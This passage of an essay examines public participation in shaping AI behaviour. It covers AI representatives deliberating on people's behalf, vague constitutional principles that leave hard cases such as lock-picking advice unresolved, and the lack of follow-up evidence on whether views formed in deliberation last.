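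*Habermolt* proposes having AI representatives deliberate for participants to save them time. It argues that software can already combine thousands of opinions, and that deliberation is limited by how much people are willing to read and write. But a person might change her mind through that reading and writing. If Leila's representative concedes a point to Tom's, Leila hasn't heard the argument and may not accept it. Her representative's final position would be a prediction of her considered judgment, and somebody would have to check it by asking her.

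### Principles that leave hard cases open

Leila and Tom might both agree that an assistant should share information about locks responsibly. They would still disagree about whether it should explain how to open one without a key, because "responsibly" means something different to each of them. Groups can often agree on a principle because it leaves such questions unanswered.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) objects that when a constitution says to choose the reply with "the most good qualities", whoever compares the replies decides what counts as good. That may be a company, a crowdworker or another AI system, and the public has no influence over that judgment. Precise rules are easier to apply consistently, but if the public votes on them, people's answers combine what they want with their predictions of what each rule would do. Ana and Ben, who weigh burglaries and lockouts identically, would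 vote for opposite rules about locks because they disagree about what the rules would do.

Defenders of public constitutions can answer that legitimacy matters even when the wording is loose. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes community processes as a way to validate that a constitution reflects the judgment of more than a small engineering team. That is a fair point about who has authority over the text, but it would be stronger if the same community had also judged some hard cases. A group could agree on a principle, apply it privately to 20 difficult replies, and then revise it after discussing the replies on which members differed. If they still couldn't apply it consistently, the developer would know that members had agreed only on the wording.

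### Whether the new views last

No published results from the exercises in the table, the Habermas machine or Schaekermann's experiment include a follow-up in which the same people answered the same questions weeks later. STELA and the Meta poll measured opinion before and after discussion, and Schaekermann's workers gave their last answers within hours of their first. Hu and colleagues, who studied consistency within an online experiment, reconvened their juries but gave them similar cases rather than the same ones. We therefore don't know whether any of these methods produces views about AI that are more stable than ordinary harm ratings.

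The nearest evidence comes from politics. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Dallas for a deliberative poll, "America in One Room", and also surveyed a control group that stayed at home. About a year later, the participants' voting intentions and behaviour still differed from the control group's. Fishkin's team think this is because the participants had become more engaged in public life.

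A weekend of discussion can therefore have effects that last for a year. But someone may vote differently because she now follows the news, even though her opinion on a particular policy has returned to what it was before the discussion. The participants had also spent several days on major national issues they would keep hearing about until the election. Someone who discusses six chatbot replies for 90 minutes gets far less practice, and probably won't think about them again until a researcher follows up.

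Repeating STELA's anonymous ratings a month later would have taken little effort, since there were 44 participants and the survey took about half an hour. If the ratings had stayed as they were after the discussion, persuasion would be a more plausible explanation than momentary group pressure. If they had returned to their pre-discussion levels, the rules would reflect what participants thought in a group on one evening about conversations someone else had picked.
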